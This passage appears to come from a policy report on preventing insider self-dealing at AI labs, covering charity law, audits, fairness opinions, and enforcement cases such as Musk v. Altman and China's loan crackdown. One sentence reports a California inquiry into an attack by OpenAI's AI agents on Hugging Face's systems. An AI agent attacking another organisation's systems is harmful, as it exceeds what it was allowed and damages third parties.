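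OpenAI's 2024 tax return lists Delaware as the nonprofit's legal home, so section 5233 does not directly govern its board. California's attorney general does supervise the charitable assets the nonprofit holds in California. Even if section 5233 did apply, it covers only deals the charity is a party to, so it would not cover a contract between OpenAI Group and an executive's company.

Under the federal excess-benefit rules, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) presumes that a charity's deal is fair if people without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on suitable data about comparable prices and recorded their reasons at the time. The IRS can still challenge the deal, but it needs evidence that outweighs the data they relied on.

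These rules also count benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls. Control generally means holding more than half of the company's votes or value. The Foundation owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI Group but appoints all its directors, so the rules arguably cover an inflated contract between OpenAI Group and an insider. However, a supplier generally counts as an insider only if insiders together hold more than 35% of it, a threshold like the one on Schedule L. Altman's stake in Helion does not reach that threshold by itself.

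Private foundations, which usually depend on one donor or a small group, face a near-total ban on deals with insiders. A private foundation cannot buy a building from one of its directors, even at half the market price. But it can pay insiders reasonable amounts for professional services it needs and accept interest-free loans from them.

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity despite its name. Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it kept this status after the recapitalization, and OpenAI claimed the status on the 2024 return. The return also reported a conflict-of-interest policy and no business deals between the nonprofit and its insiders. The absence of reported deals is reassuring about the nonprofit, which had one employee, but the return's answer doesn't cover contracts the company signed.

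Reclassifying the Foundation as a private foundation would impose the ban on self-dealing, but it would also bring other restrictions. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* explains that a private foundation faces heavy taxes if it keeps more than 20% of a business, so the Foundation might have to sell some of its shares. It would also have to meet a 5% annual payout requirement that doesn't apply to public charities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. On assets of $167 billion, that is more than $8 billion a year. Congress could avoid these side effects by applying only the self-dealing ban to charities that control large companies.

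### Who could replace the minority shareholders

A charity has no minority shareholders who could approve a deal. Delaware's corporate law largely addresses this by treating a nonprofit's members as its stockholders, and OpenAI's nonprofit reported on its 2024 tax return, signed in November 2025, that it had members or others with the power to elect directors. But at charities whose boards choose their own successors, the directors are often the only members, so a vote of the members could be a second vote by the same people.

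For some deals, a vote by OpenAI Group's minority shareholders would help the charity. If OpenAI paid too much for Helion's electricity, Microsoft and the employees who own shares would lose money along with the Foundation. Some shareholders would have to abstain, including SoftBank, whose fund also backs Helion. But in a deal between OpenAI Group and the Foundation, the minority shareholders would gain whatever the charity lost. A minority vote on the 2025 recapitalization would have given the decision to shareholders whose interests were opposed to the charity's.

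Directors who serve only the nonprofit are the closest substitute in such a deal. The Foundation has two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, whom it appointed about six weeks before California's deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. SB 21 requires at least two directors on an independent committee, so they could negotiate for the Foundation, but a conflict for either would leave too few to form one. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by comparison, has a fully independent board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

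According to OpenAI's tax return, the nonprofit's eight outside directors each received between $53,494 and $143,702 from related organizations in 2024, and nothing from the nonprofit. These are ordinary fees for a large company's directors, but a person who bargains against a company should not depend on it for pay. The Foundation can now afford to pay its own directors.

Eldar and Ørberg propose that a nonprofit's board be independent of anyone with a financial stake in the company it controls. They found no jurisdiction that requires this. They would allow founders and donors without such stakes to serve, because these people may defend the mission against investors. But their test would miss one of the main risks at OpenAI, since Altman has no direct equity in the company but owns large stakes in its business partners. The test should also cover stakes in the company's suppliers and customers.

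The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee already gives OpenAI a model for a stronger committee. It can stop a release and, according to Not For Private Gain, owes its duty only to the mission. The Foundation could seek a second committee with a similar power to block contracts with insiders. That committee would need its own financial advisers, because expertise in AI safety is little help in judging whether the price in an electricity contract is fair.

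At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could approve deals with the founders' companies. They have no financial interest in Anthropic, so their consent would be a better safeguard than that of most shareholders. But they serve one-year terms and have no authority over daily management, so they would need a right to see contracts early and enough time to study them.

A lab could also notify a regulator before a deal closes. OpenAI already owes California's attorney general 21 days' notice before a change of control, and that requirement could be extended to large contracts with insiders. California's self-dealing statute encourages charities to notify the attorney general voluntarily by shortening the period for a lawsuit from as much as ten years to two if they do. An attorney general represents the public and isn't chosen by the lab's directors. However, the office may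 lack the staff to assess a computing contract in three weeks, and a company might present the office's silence as approval. Notice would work better if the company had to send the rejected bids along with the winning one.

Bebchuk and Hamdani proposed in 2017 that public investors help choose some of the independent directors who review a controller's deals, for instance by electing them or vetoing their reappointment. These directors would then have less reason to please the controller. Now that Anthropic is listed, it could let Class A shareholders other than the founders elect one director to review the founders' outside dealings. That director would probably watch more closely for overpriced contracts than for profitable deals that harmed the mission.

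The Foundation has no public investors, so someone else would have to choose such a director. If an attorney general chose, the director would be independent of OpenAI, but an elected politician would gain influence over a leading AI lab. A group of established charities that receive no grants from the Foundation could nominate candidates instead.

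## Audits and independent valuations

Directors who approve a deal with an insider usually rely on outside professionals for some of their information. An auditor checks whether the company has reported the deal properly, and a valuer gives an opinion on the price. Both checks are narrower than the resulting reports may suggest.

### What auditors do about related parties

Auditors of American listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), while auditors of private companies and charities follow a separate standard with similar aims.

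Under the PCAOB's *AS 2410*, the auditor starts by asking managers who the company's related parties are, what business it did with each, and why it dealt with them instead of an unrelated party. The auditor also asks which of these deals bypassed the company's approval rules. The auditor then puts the same questions to other people likely to know, such as in-house lawyers and internal auditors, and asks the board's audit committee whether it has concerns.

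The auditor must test whether the list of related parties is complete, partly by reading the minutes of board meetings. Tax filings, conflict-of-interest statements and executives' expense claims can reveal a relationship that managers left out. Odd terms can also reveal one, such as an interest-free loan or a pair of deals in which each side pays the other about the same amount. If something looks suspicious, asking managers about it isn't enough. If the auditor finds an undisclosed relationship, the auditor has to work out why nobody mentioned it and consider looking for more.

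The auditor reads the contract for each deal that the company must disclose or that poses a significant risk, compares it with managers' explanation of the deal's purpose, and checks whether the right people approved the deal. The auditor then tells the audit committee about any deals that lacked approval or appear to have no business purpose, but the standard does not require the auditor to tell the public.

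The auditor has to examine whether a deal's terms were fair mainly when managers state in the accounts that it was on arm's-length terms. If the evidence is insufficient and managers won't change the statement, the auditor should issue a qualified or adverse opinion, which warns readers about the accounts. According to the standard, however, it may be impossible to know what unrelated parties would have agreed, except for routine transactions. A company can also avoid this test by not making the statement.

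### What an audit leaves out

A lab could pay an executive's company twice the market price for electricity, disclose the contract correctly and receive a clean audit opinion. The opinion would mean only that the accounts reported the payment properly, not that the lab had needed the electricity, that the price was reasonable or that the contract served the mission.

An auditor may also be unable to find a relationship that managers conceal if no available record shows it. In indirect tunneling, for example, a lab's supplier might give the chief executive's private company a discount. Only those two companies would have records of the discount, and the lab's auditor normally has no right to inspect those records.

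Auditors don't always do the work that the standard requires. The PCAOB's *Broker-Dealer Audit Focus* reports continuing deficiencies in how auditors of securities firms test dealings with parent companies and affiliates. Those firms are very different from AI labs, but their related parties are usually easy to identify, so hidden relationships don't fully explain the failures.

### Audits and theft at charities

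American charities' tax returns include a question about diverted assets, which has allowed researchers to compare charities that reported losses with those that did not. In *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2015) studied 764 reports of diversion from 2008 to 2012 and matched each one with a charity of similar size in the same field and year that reported no diversion.

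A charity must report a diversion if it exceeds $250,000, 5% of the charity's assets or 5% of the charity's gross receipts. Half the reports identified someone inside the charity as responsible, and 38% identified nobody. Only 319 reports gave an amount, and the average loss in those was $1.5 million.

About 52% of the charities that reported diversions had undergone an audit, compared with 67% of the others. The difference remained after Harris and colleagues controlled for ten other governance features and for characteristics such as growth and complexity. They report that audits were associated with a 35% lower likelihood of a diversion, but that figure is the raw coefficient from their logistic regression, which corresponds to a reduction of about 30% in the odds.

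Diversions were also less common at charities that had a conflict-of-interest policy, kept management in-house, or had their board review the tax return before filing it. Charities with government grants, public debt or restricted donations also reported fewer, perhaps because funders and lenders were watching. Audit committees, independent directors and whistleblower policies made no clear difference once the other factors were accounted for. Audit committees may still help, but most charities with one also had an audit, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

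A theft enters these data only if the charity notices and reports it. Well-governed charities are more likely to do both, so the results may understate the benefit of good governance. Harris and colleagues also had to remove 53 charities that had mistakenly reported a diversion. More seriously, careful managers may both hire auditors and prevent theft in other ways, and the study cannot show which of these reduced the losses.

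The definition of a diversion matters even more for an AI lab, because it covers theft and unauthorized use of assets and would probably exclude an inflated contract that the board had approved. Over half the charities in the sample also had annual budgets below $1 million. The study gives good reason to think audits discourage embezzlement, but it provides little evidence about tunneling through large, authorized deals.

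### What happens when the law requires an audit

Many American states require audits only of charities with revenue above a threshold. Charities just above and just below the threshold should otherwise be similar, so a sharp difference between them is probably due to the audit. Duguay (2024), in *The Effect of Financial Audits on Governance Practices*, used this method and found that audits caused charities to adopt conflict-of-interest and whistleblower policies and to have a committee approve the chief executive's pay. Nepotism declined, as did chief executives' pay relative to other employees' pay.

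This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison of diversions, and it concerns benefits that insiders take openly. The effects were larger where an audit committee oversaw the audit or the board was already independent, which suggests that an auditor's advice helps more when someone can act on it.

However, the method measures effects on small charities near the thresholds. Large charities are generally audited already. The Philanthropist (2013) reports that 97% of American nonprofits spending more than $40 million a year had an external audit within two years, compared with 43% of those spending less than $100,000. A 2004 California law requires charities to file audited accounts with the state's attorney general. Another audit requirement would change little at an organization as large as the OpenAI Foundation unless it also widened what the auditor examines.

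### Whether auditors' warnings came before trouble

Some evidence on auditors' warnings comes from China, where related-party deals are common and controlling shareholders used loans to take billions of yuan from listed companies (Jiang, Lee and Yue, 2009, *Tunneling through intercorporate loans*). *Auditing Related Party Transactions* (Fang, Lobo and colleagues, 2018) examined audit opinions that specifically discussed related-party deals. Companies that received these warnings were more likely to later correct their accounts because of such deals, and the warnings predicted these corrections better than other modified opinions did.

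A correction to the accounts suggests that the auditors had noticed a real problem, though it doesn't prove tunneling. Auditors warned more often when a company sold a lot to related parties or lent them a lot of money, but not when it bought a lot from them or exchanged assets or shares with them.

The labs are most exposed to tunneling through purchases, assets and shares. Their largest payments to investors are for computing, and OpenAI's nonprofit gave up technology in 2019 and its claim to profits above the caps in 2025. Chinese auditors may have considered such deals less dangerous, or found them harder to judge. Either way, the absence of a warning about a lab's purchases would not be very reassuring.

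Gao and Kling (2008), in *Corporate governance and tunneling*, also found less tunneling at Chinese companies with clean audit opinions. They interpret this as evidence that audits prevent tunneling, but auditors would also give clean opinions to companies that behaved well.

### Fairness opinions

An audit usually doesn't settle whether a price is fair, so boards turn to valuers. In a merger, the board often obtains a "fairness opinion", a letter in which an investment bank states that the price is fair from a financial point of view, but not that it is the best available. The company pays the bank for the letter, and the bank may also be advising on the deal and be due a larger fee if it closes.

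One common valuation method is to forecast the cash a business will produce and convert it into today's money with a discount rate, the annual return investors would require. Another is to compare the business with similar companies or past deals. Each method gives a range. When Microsoft bought LinkedIn, LinkedIn's bank calculated values from $110.46 to $257.96 a share, according to Wall Street Prep, a company that trains bankers. Microsoft paid $196, but a price of $130 would also have been within the range.

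The problem is worse for a fast-growing lab, because most of its expected cash is far in the future. Suppose an appraiser expects a lab to produce no spare cash for ten years, then $125 billion in the eleventh year, growing 4% a year after that. At a 12% discount rate, the lab is worth about $503 billion today. The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows the value of a claim like the one OpenAI's nonprofit used to have, which pays whatever is left after other investors' capped claims of $272 billion.

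| Assumption | Value of the lab | 26% stake | Claim above $272 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% discount rate | $503 billion | $131 billion | $231 billion |
| 12.1% discount rate | $492 billion | $128 billion | $220 billion |
| 13% discount rate | $409 billion | $106 billion | $137 billion |
| 10% discount rate | $803 billion | $209 billion | $531 billion |
| 12%, but the cash starts two years later | $401 billion | $104 billion | $129 billion |

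Raising the discount rate by a tenth of a percentage point takes almost $3 billion off the value of the 26% stake. LinkedIn's bank used discount rates from 10% to 13%. Lowering the rate from 13% to 10% roughly doubles the value of the stake and almost quadruples the value of the capped-profit claim. An appraiser could help insiders buy out a charity cheaply by choosing a rate near the top of the range, without falsifying anything.

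### Whether valuers shade their numbers

There is evidence that some valuers adjust their valuations to fit the negotiated price. *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) describes a study in which valuers raised the discount rate by an average of 0.1 percentage points when the negotiated premium over the market price was five points lower. In a typical case, that lowered the valuation by the equivalent of 1.5 points of premium, about 30% of the difference, and helped the lower price look fair.

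In *Strategic valuations in M&A fairness opinions*, Verdi used a regulatory change to study how the risk of merger lawsuits affects valuations. When the risk was high, opinions written for the company being bought contained lower valuations, mainly in deals where that company's managers were more likely to have a conflict with its shareholders. The lower valuations also made lawsuits over the price less likely.

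Other research is more favorable to the banks. Cain found in *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers* that banks working for the company being bought valued it correctly on average in deals from 1998 to 2005. Banks working for buyers tended to value the target well above the offer price, which makes an acquisition look like a bargain. That bias was no greater when the bank's fee depended on completing the deal. Calomiris and Hitscherich (2005) also concluded that fees mostly fit a benign explanation, that banks charge more for harder or riskier work.

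These results are compatible if most valuations are honest and the biased ones occur mainly in deals with conflicts of interest. Investors seem wary in any case. Makhija and Narayanan (2007) found in *Fairness Opinions in Mergers and Acquisitions* that shareholders on both sides discounted deals in which the advisers supplied the opinion.

Paying a valuer a fixed fee is a sensible precaution, but Cain's results suggest that it might not remove the bias. Scrutinizing the valuer's assumptions may reduce it more. The bias in discount rates has fallen in recent years, especially at investment banks, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance attributes this to the Delaware Court of Chancery's criticism of Goldman Sachs's valuations. Who chooses the valuer probably matters too. In OpenAI's recapitalization, the board had its own advisers, and Delaware's attorney general also hired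 a bank, which had less reason to please OpenAI.

When a lab makes a deal with an insider, the disinterested directors could choose the valuer and publish the main assumptions, along with what the price would have been under reasonable alternatives. Readers could then see whether the deal was fair only under a particular assumption, such as a 13% discount rate.

### What a mission audit would cover

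Ordinary accounts do not contain everything needed to detect tunneling at a mission-bound lab. A broader audit would have to cover at least four more subjects. The last column of the table gives examples of past outside scrutiny.

| Subject | What the auditor would compare | Examples of outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders' interests | A register of insiders' stakes, loans and family interests, against the lab's suppliers and customers | Musk's lawyers questioned Altman in court about his stakes in nine companies |
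| Computing prices | Unredacted contracts, against what unconnected customers pay | Financial auditors read important related-party contracts, but seldom have to judge the price |
| Technology and staff | Records of copied models, licenses and working hours, against what the lab received in return | OpenAI says it had an independent valuation for its 2019 transfer |
| Governing documents | Each new version against the last, including side agreements and proxies | Two attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's 2025 changes |

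The register would need lower thresholds than the disclosure rules to cover holdings like Altman's in Reddit. It should also list discounts, loans and investments that insiders' other companies receive from the lab's suppliers. An insider could lie about these, but a signed false statement would be much easier to act on than a failure to mention them. The lab could also require executives, by contract, to give the auditor access to the records of companies they control.

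Movements of staff and technology need their own records because the accounts may not reveal them. If 200 researchers paid $1 million a year each spend half their time helping an executive's other company, the lab loses $100 million of labor a year, but its accounts show only normal salaries. It may lose far more if the other company owns what they invent. The auditor would need technical specialists to judge these losses and to compare chips of different speeds.

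For governing documents, the auditor would check who gained or lost votes with each change and whether the required people had consented.

The lab's managers should not hire this auditor or receive the only copy of the report. The two directors who serve only the OpenAI Foundation could commission the audit there, and the trustees could do so at Anthropic. A public summary could state how much, in total, payments to insiders' companies exceeded comparable prices, without revealing the price of any chip. Such an audit would be intrusive and expensive, though labs that spend tens of billions of dollars with their own investors can afford it. A clean result could also give false confidence if the auditor missed something.

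### OpenAI's own reviews

OpenAI's audit committee, which the board set up after Altman returned in 2023, is already responsible for part of this work. The House Oversight Committee quoted press reports that the previous board had known little about Altman's investments, and that this had "made it impossible to understand" how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

In its May 2026 letter, the House committee asked OpenAI for a briefing on how the audit committee identifies and prevents conflicts. It also requested, by May 22, all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. These requests were not findings of wrongdoing. At that point, the public did not know which deals the audit committee had reviewed, what evidence it had used or whether it had ever rejected one. Because the audit committee's members are OpenAI directors, even a thorough review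 would not be an outside check.

An outside law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed Altman's dismissal. It interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. The board cited the review when it expressed full confidence in Altman and Greg Brockman as leaders. The board could judge their fitness to run the company without anyone having compared the price of any contract with what another supplier would have charged.

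## Enforcement by regulators and courts

An audit that uncovers an unfair deal does little good unless someone can challenge the deal in court. At a charity, very few people have standing, the legal right to do so.

| Who can act | What they can challenge | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Misuse of a charity's assets | Small staffs |
| Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Benefits that a charity gives insiders above fair value | It examines few charities |
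| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | False or missing disclosure to investors | A fully disclosed deal can still be unfair |
| A charity's directors | Harm to the charity | They may have approved the deal themselves |
| Stockholders of a PBC | Disloyalty by insiders and, with enough shares, neglect of the public benefit | They may gain from neglecting the mission |
| Donors | Usually nothing once they have made the gift | They need a special agreement or statute |

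Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The beneficiaries cannot sue for themselves. California lets a single director of a California charity sue when the other directors refuse, but OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

No public official is assigned to protect a PBC's mission. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's listing price of $83 a share, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. OpenAI Group is unlisted, and investors recently valued it at $1.25 trillion, so its stockholders would together need about $25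 billion of stock to sue.

A small stockholder could sue over an inflated contract with an executive's company, because the ownership threshold does not apply to ordinary claims that an insider was disloyal. It does apply to suits over harm to the mission. The OpenAI Foundation easily owns enough shares to bring such a suit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has good reason to defend the mission, but its special stock has no market value and may not meet the threshold.

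### How much oversight the states can afford

*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) counted about 355 full-time staff in state offices overseeing charities. Nearly a third of the offices had less than one full-time person. The country has more than a million charities, or roughly 3,000 for each staff member.

A state with enough lawyers can still win a case against powerful insiders. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the National Rifle Association (NRA) and its leaders in 2020 over lavish spending and deals with insiders. In February 2024 a jury ordered Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA for three decades, to repay about $4.35 million.

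The NRA called the case political. That objection had some basis, because New York Attorney General Letitia James, a Democrat, had called the NRA a "terrorist organization" while running for office. A judge dismissed her request to dissolve the NRA but let the financial claims go to a jury trial. A prosecutor's motives are a reason to look closely at a case, but they don't show that the spending was proper.

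### The federal tax on excess benefits

When a charity gives an insider more than it gets back, federal law taxes the insider on the difference. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation paid one of its directors $40 million for a building worth $30 million. The director would owe a 25% tax on the $10 million excess benefit, or $2.5 million, and would also have to return the $10 million with interest. If he did not return it in time, he would owe a further tax of 200%, or $20 million.

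Directors who knowingly approved the purchase would owe a tax of 10% of the excess, or $1 million here, but the law caps the total at $20,000 for each transaction. The taxes go to the government, so the charity recovers only the $10 million and the interest.

These penalties look severe, but they deter a calculating insider only if he expects to be caught. If the director corrects the deal after the IRS finds it, he pays back $12.5 million, ignoring interest, on a gain of $10 million. With a probability *p* of being caught, his expected gain in millions of dollars is:

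10 − 12.5p

This is positive unless *p* is above 80%. The Government Accountability Office found that the IRS examined only about 0.7% of charities' returns in 2013, and the IRS seldom imposes the tax. The Foundation would attract more scrutiny than a typical charity because it is far more prominent, and a director would also risk his reputation, but the tax by itself is a weak deterrent.

The IRS can also lose cases it brings, particularly those that depend on a valuation. In 1995 the Caracci family of Mississippi transferred three nonprofit home health agencies to companies it owned. The companies took on the agencies' debts but paid nothing more. The IRS initially demanded more than $250 million in taxes and penalties. In 2002 the Tax Court put the excess benefit at about $5.2 million, but in 2006 an appeals court found none, because the agencies had been losing money and owed more than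 they were worth.

Like the Caraccis' transfer, OpenAI's in 2019 moved a charity's business into a company before anyone knew what the business would earn, though OpenAI's nonprofit did receive a capped stake in return. If the IRS challenged that exchange, it would have the same difficulty proving what untested assets had been worth years earlier.

The IRS can also revoke a charity's tax exemption. That would be an odd remedy for tunneling, because the victim would bear the cost.

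### China's campaign against loans to controllers

Jiang, Lee and Yue studied the clearest case of successful large-scale enforcement, which involved Chinese listed companies. Between 1996 and 2006, controlling shareholders used loans to take billions of yuan from hundreds of these companies. Many of the loans carried no interest, and many controllers never repaid them.

A listed company could go for years without showing a loss on such a loan, because it recorded the loan as an asset under "other receivables". Anyone who read the balance sheet could therefore see the practice. Jiang and his co-authors found that companies with large "other receivables" balances later performed worse and were more likely to get into serious financial trouble. Auditors were also more likely to qualify their opinions on these companies' accounts.

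In 2001 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) told listed companies to stop lending to their controllers, but its survey at the end of 2002 found that controllers owed money to 676 of 1,175 listed companies, about 96.7 billion yuan in all. In 2003 the CSRC and the agency that manages state-owned companies told listed companies to cut these balances by at least 30% a year. If every company had done so for three years, about 33 billion yuan would have remained at the end of 2005, but the actual figure was around 46 billion.

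The warnings failed largely because the CSRC could discipline the listed companies but had little authority over the parent companies that had taken the money. Local governments owned many of these parents and had reasons to protect them. A fine on the listed company would also have fallen partly on the minority shareholders who had already lost money.

The government changed its approach in late 2005, when China's cabinet, the State Council, set the end of 2006 as a deadline for repayment. Regulators published the names of controllers who still owed money. In June 2006 legislators made it a crime for directors or controllers to cause a listed company heavy losses through disloyal dealings, with prison terms of up to seven years. That November, eight government bodies jointly threatened action against the people in charge of parent companies that had not paid. By the end of the year, according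 to the CSRC, companies had settled or started to settle more than four-fifths of the money owed at the start of the year.

This success came from pressure on the people who held the money. The state also had two advantages that regulators of AI labs would lack. A loan has a known amount, so nobody had to argue about a fair price, and the state could threaten the careers of managers at companies it owned.

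Enforcement may not have been the only cause of the improvement. In 2005 China also began letting controllers sell previously non-tradable shares, which gave them more to gain from a high share price and less reason to strip assets from their companies. Some parent companies also repaid with shares or other assets instead of cash, and if those assets were overvalued, part of the loss would have remained.

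After visible loans were banned, controllers could still make them in concealed form, as the case of the drugmaker Kangmei shows. Between 2016 and 2018, Kangmei transferred about 11.6 billion yuan to its controlling shareholder and related parties without proper approval, and its accounts greatly overstated its cash. In 2021 a court ordered Kangmei and others to pay about 2.46 billion yuan to some 52,000 investors. This single case does not show how common such transfers had become.

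Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether insiders switch methods when the law restricts one. In Bulgaria, Atanasov and colleagues found signs that controllers took more cash once the law stopped them from diluting other shareholders. In Israel, Fried and colleagues found that other deals with insiders shrank along with controllers' pay. The Israeli reform covered most of the obvious substitutes, which probably explains the difference.

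### Musk v. Altman

A court came close to examining OpenAI's history in May 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who had donated about $38 million to the nonprofit. Musk alleged that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars on the nonprofit, and that Microsoft had helped them.

Musk first had to explain why a donor could sue. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) reports that the two sides argued over whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" his donations. Musk contended that a statute lets a donor sue if a charity solicits a donation and then misuses it. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts were unconditional, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). California's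 attorney general declined in 2025 to join the lawsuit.

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and end its for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He also asked the court to award damages to OpenAI's charity. His expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

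The case was decided on timing. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. He sued on August 5, 2024, so the cutoff was August 5, 2021 for the first claim and August 5, 2022 for the second. The cutoff for the third claim was November 14, 2021, according to The American Bazaar.

Musk testified that he did not realize OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business until 2022, when he heard that Microsoft planned to invest $10 billion. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to settle this question before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

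On May 18, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. The jury did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust or profited unjustly. It also did not reach OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

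OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, objected to calling the decision technical. He called it "substantive," arguing that Musk had held back his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. Savitt has a point, because deadlines exist partly to stop people from waiting until a lawsuit becomes useful. But a finding that Musk waited too long does not establish whether the charity received a fair price in 2019.

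Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and that the verdict would set a precedent for people to "loot charities". Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get a new trial rather than an immediate ruling against OpenAI.

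Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for victims of tunneling at a private company. A three-year limit that started when Altman proposed working with Helion would have run out before the public learned what his stake was worth. Courts can start the limit later if a victim could not reasonably have discovered the harm, but it is hard to claim ignorance of a restructuring the company announced.

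California's attorney general generally has ten years to enforce a charitable trust. If that period began with the 2019 transfer, it would last until 2029. The verdict against Musk does not bind the state.

### The inquiries in Washington

On May 8, 2026, during the trial, House Oversight Committee chair James Comer wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether executives use charities' money to inflate the value of other companies they hold stakes in. That would cover the reported proposal for OpenAI to invest in Helion, though the money might have come from OpenAI's business rather than its charity.

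The committee can issue subpoenas, but the letter was only a request. The committee said the inquiry's results would inform possible legislation on conflicts of interest and audits. Congress cannot order an executive to repay money, so the inquiry would mainly help by making documents public or changing the rules for future deals.

Four days after Comer's letter, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others sent the SEC their letter about OpenAI's filings. They wrote on behalf of state pension funds, so they were concerned more with investors than with the charity. They warned that failing to disclose conflicts would expose OpenAI to investigation under securities law, Bloomberg Law reports.

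While OpenAI's listing is on hold, the SEC's staff can still question the company about its confidential draft. The SEC can fine a listed company that conceals an insider's deal. In 2023 the ride-hailing company Lyft paid $10 million for failing to disclose a director's role in a shareholder's pre-IPO sale of about $424 million of stock. Lyft's shareholders ultimately bore that cost.

OpenAI's supporters could reasonably suspect that politics or Musk's influence played a part in the letters from Comer and Knudsen. Both men are Republicans, and Musk has been one of the party's largest donors. Comer also signed his letter alone, and the committee's senior Democrat only received a copy. But both letters followed new press reports and testimony about Altman's investments, which gave officials enough reason to ask questions. A shareholder group had also just asked the SEC to look closely at the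 filings of Musk's own company, SpaceX.

The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists a California inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and a Federal Trade Commission investigation of safety and privacy at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither primarily concerns deals with insiders, though investigators may come across documents relevant to such deals.

### What California and Delaware can monitor

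California has the most detailed continuing rights over OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's senior managers to be available to meet the state's lawyers every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Before these meetings, OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.

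The Foundation must also give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must include all the material facts, or it does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to review the transaction and charge their reasonable costs to the Foundation. This partly makes up for the small size of state offices, since they can get a valuation without using their own budgets. But the Foundation pays even if the company's investors want the deal.

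Neither an inflated contract with an executive's company nor an underpriced sale of ordinary shares would trigger the notice requirement. The state's lawyers could ask about both at a quarterly meeting, but they would first have to know or suspect that something was wrong.

The memorandum sets no fines. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which could order OpenAI to keep its promises. The state's agreement not to object depends on the accuracy of the information OpenAI gave it, so the attorney general can also argue that the agreement no longer holds if that information was false or incomplete. Both sides must consent in writing to end the memorandum.

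Delaware secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but its announcement doesn't specify how many days' notice or mention regular meetings. Delaware's attorney general can still use her general power to protect the state's charities.

California also had an economic interest in OpenAI. The memorandum opens with OpenAI's contribution to the state's jobs and tax revenue, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters in California. A state that wants a large employer to stay may hesitate to punish it. The attorneys general nevertheless persuaded OpenAI to drop its plan to end the nonprofit's control, which no private lawsuit had achieved.

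Neither state has comparable rights over Anthropic, because it is not a charity. If an insider there took value from the company, its stockholders would have to sue, or the SEC would have to find a failure to disclose.

### Stopping a deal or undoing it

Courts can sometimes recover large sums after an unfair transaction. In 2005 the copper producer Southern Peru bought a mining company from its controlling shareholder, Grupo México, for more than $3 billion in stock. A Delaware judge ruled in 2011 that Southern Peru had paid over $1 billion too much and ordered Grupo México to pay about $2 billion, including interest. The remedy worked because one wealthy company had received the excess and could return it.

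Deals are harder to reverse after people have relied on them. A Delaware judge canceled Musk's roughly $56 billion Tesla pay package in January 2024. The state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025 because canceling it would have left him unpaid for six years of work that he could not take back. The court awarded Tesla $1 in damages.

Reversing OpenAI's recapitalization would be even harder. Since October 2025, employees and early investors have sold shares to buyers who paid full price and had no part in the recapitalization. The company has also raised money and signed contracts based on its new structure.

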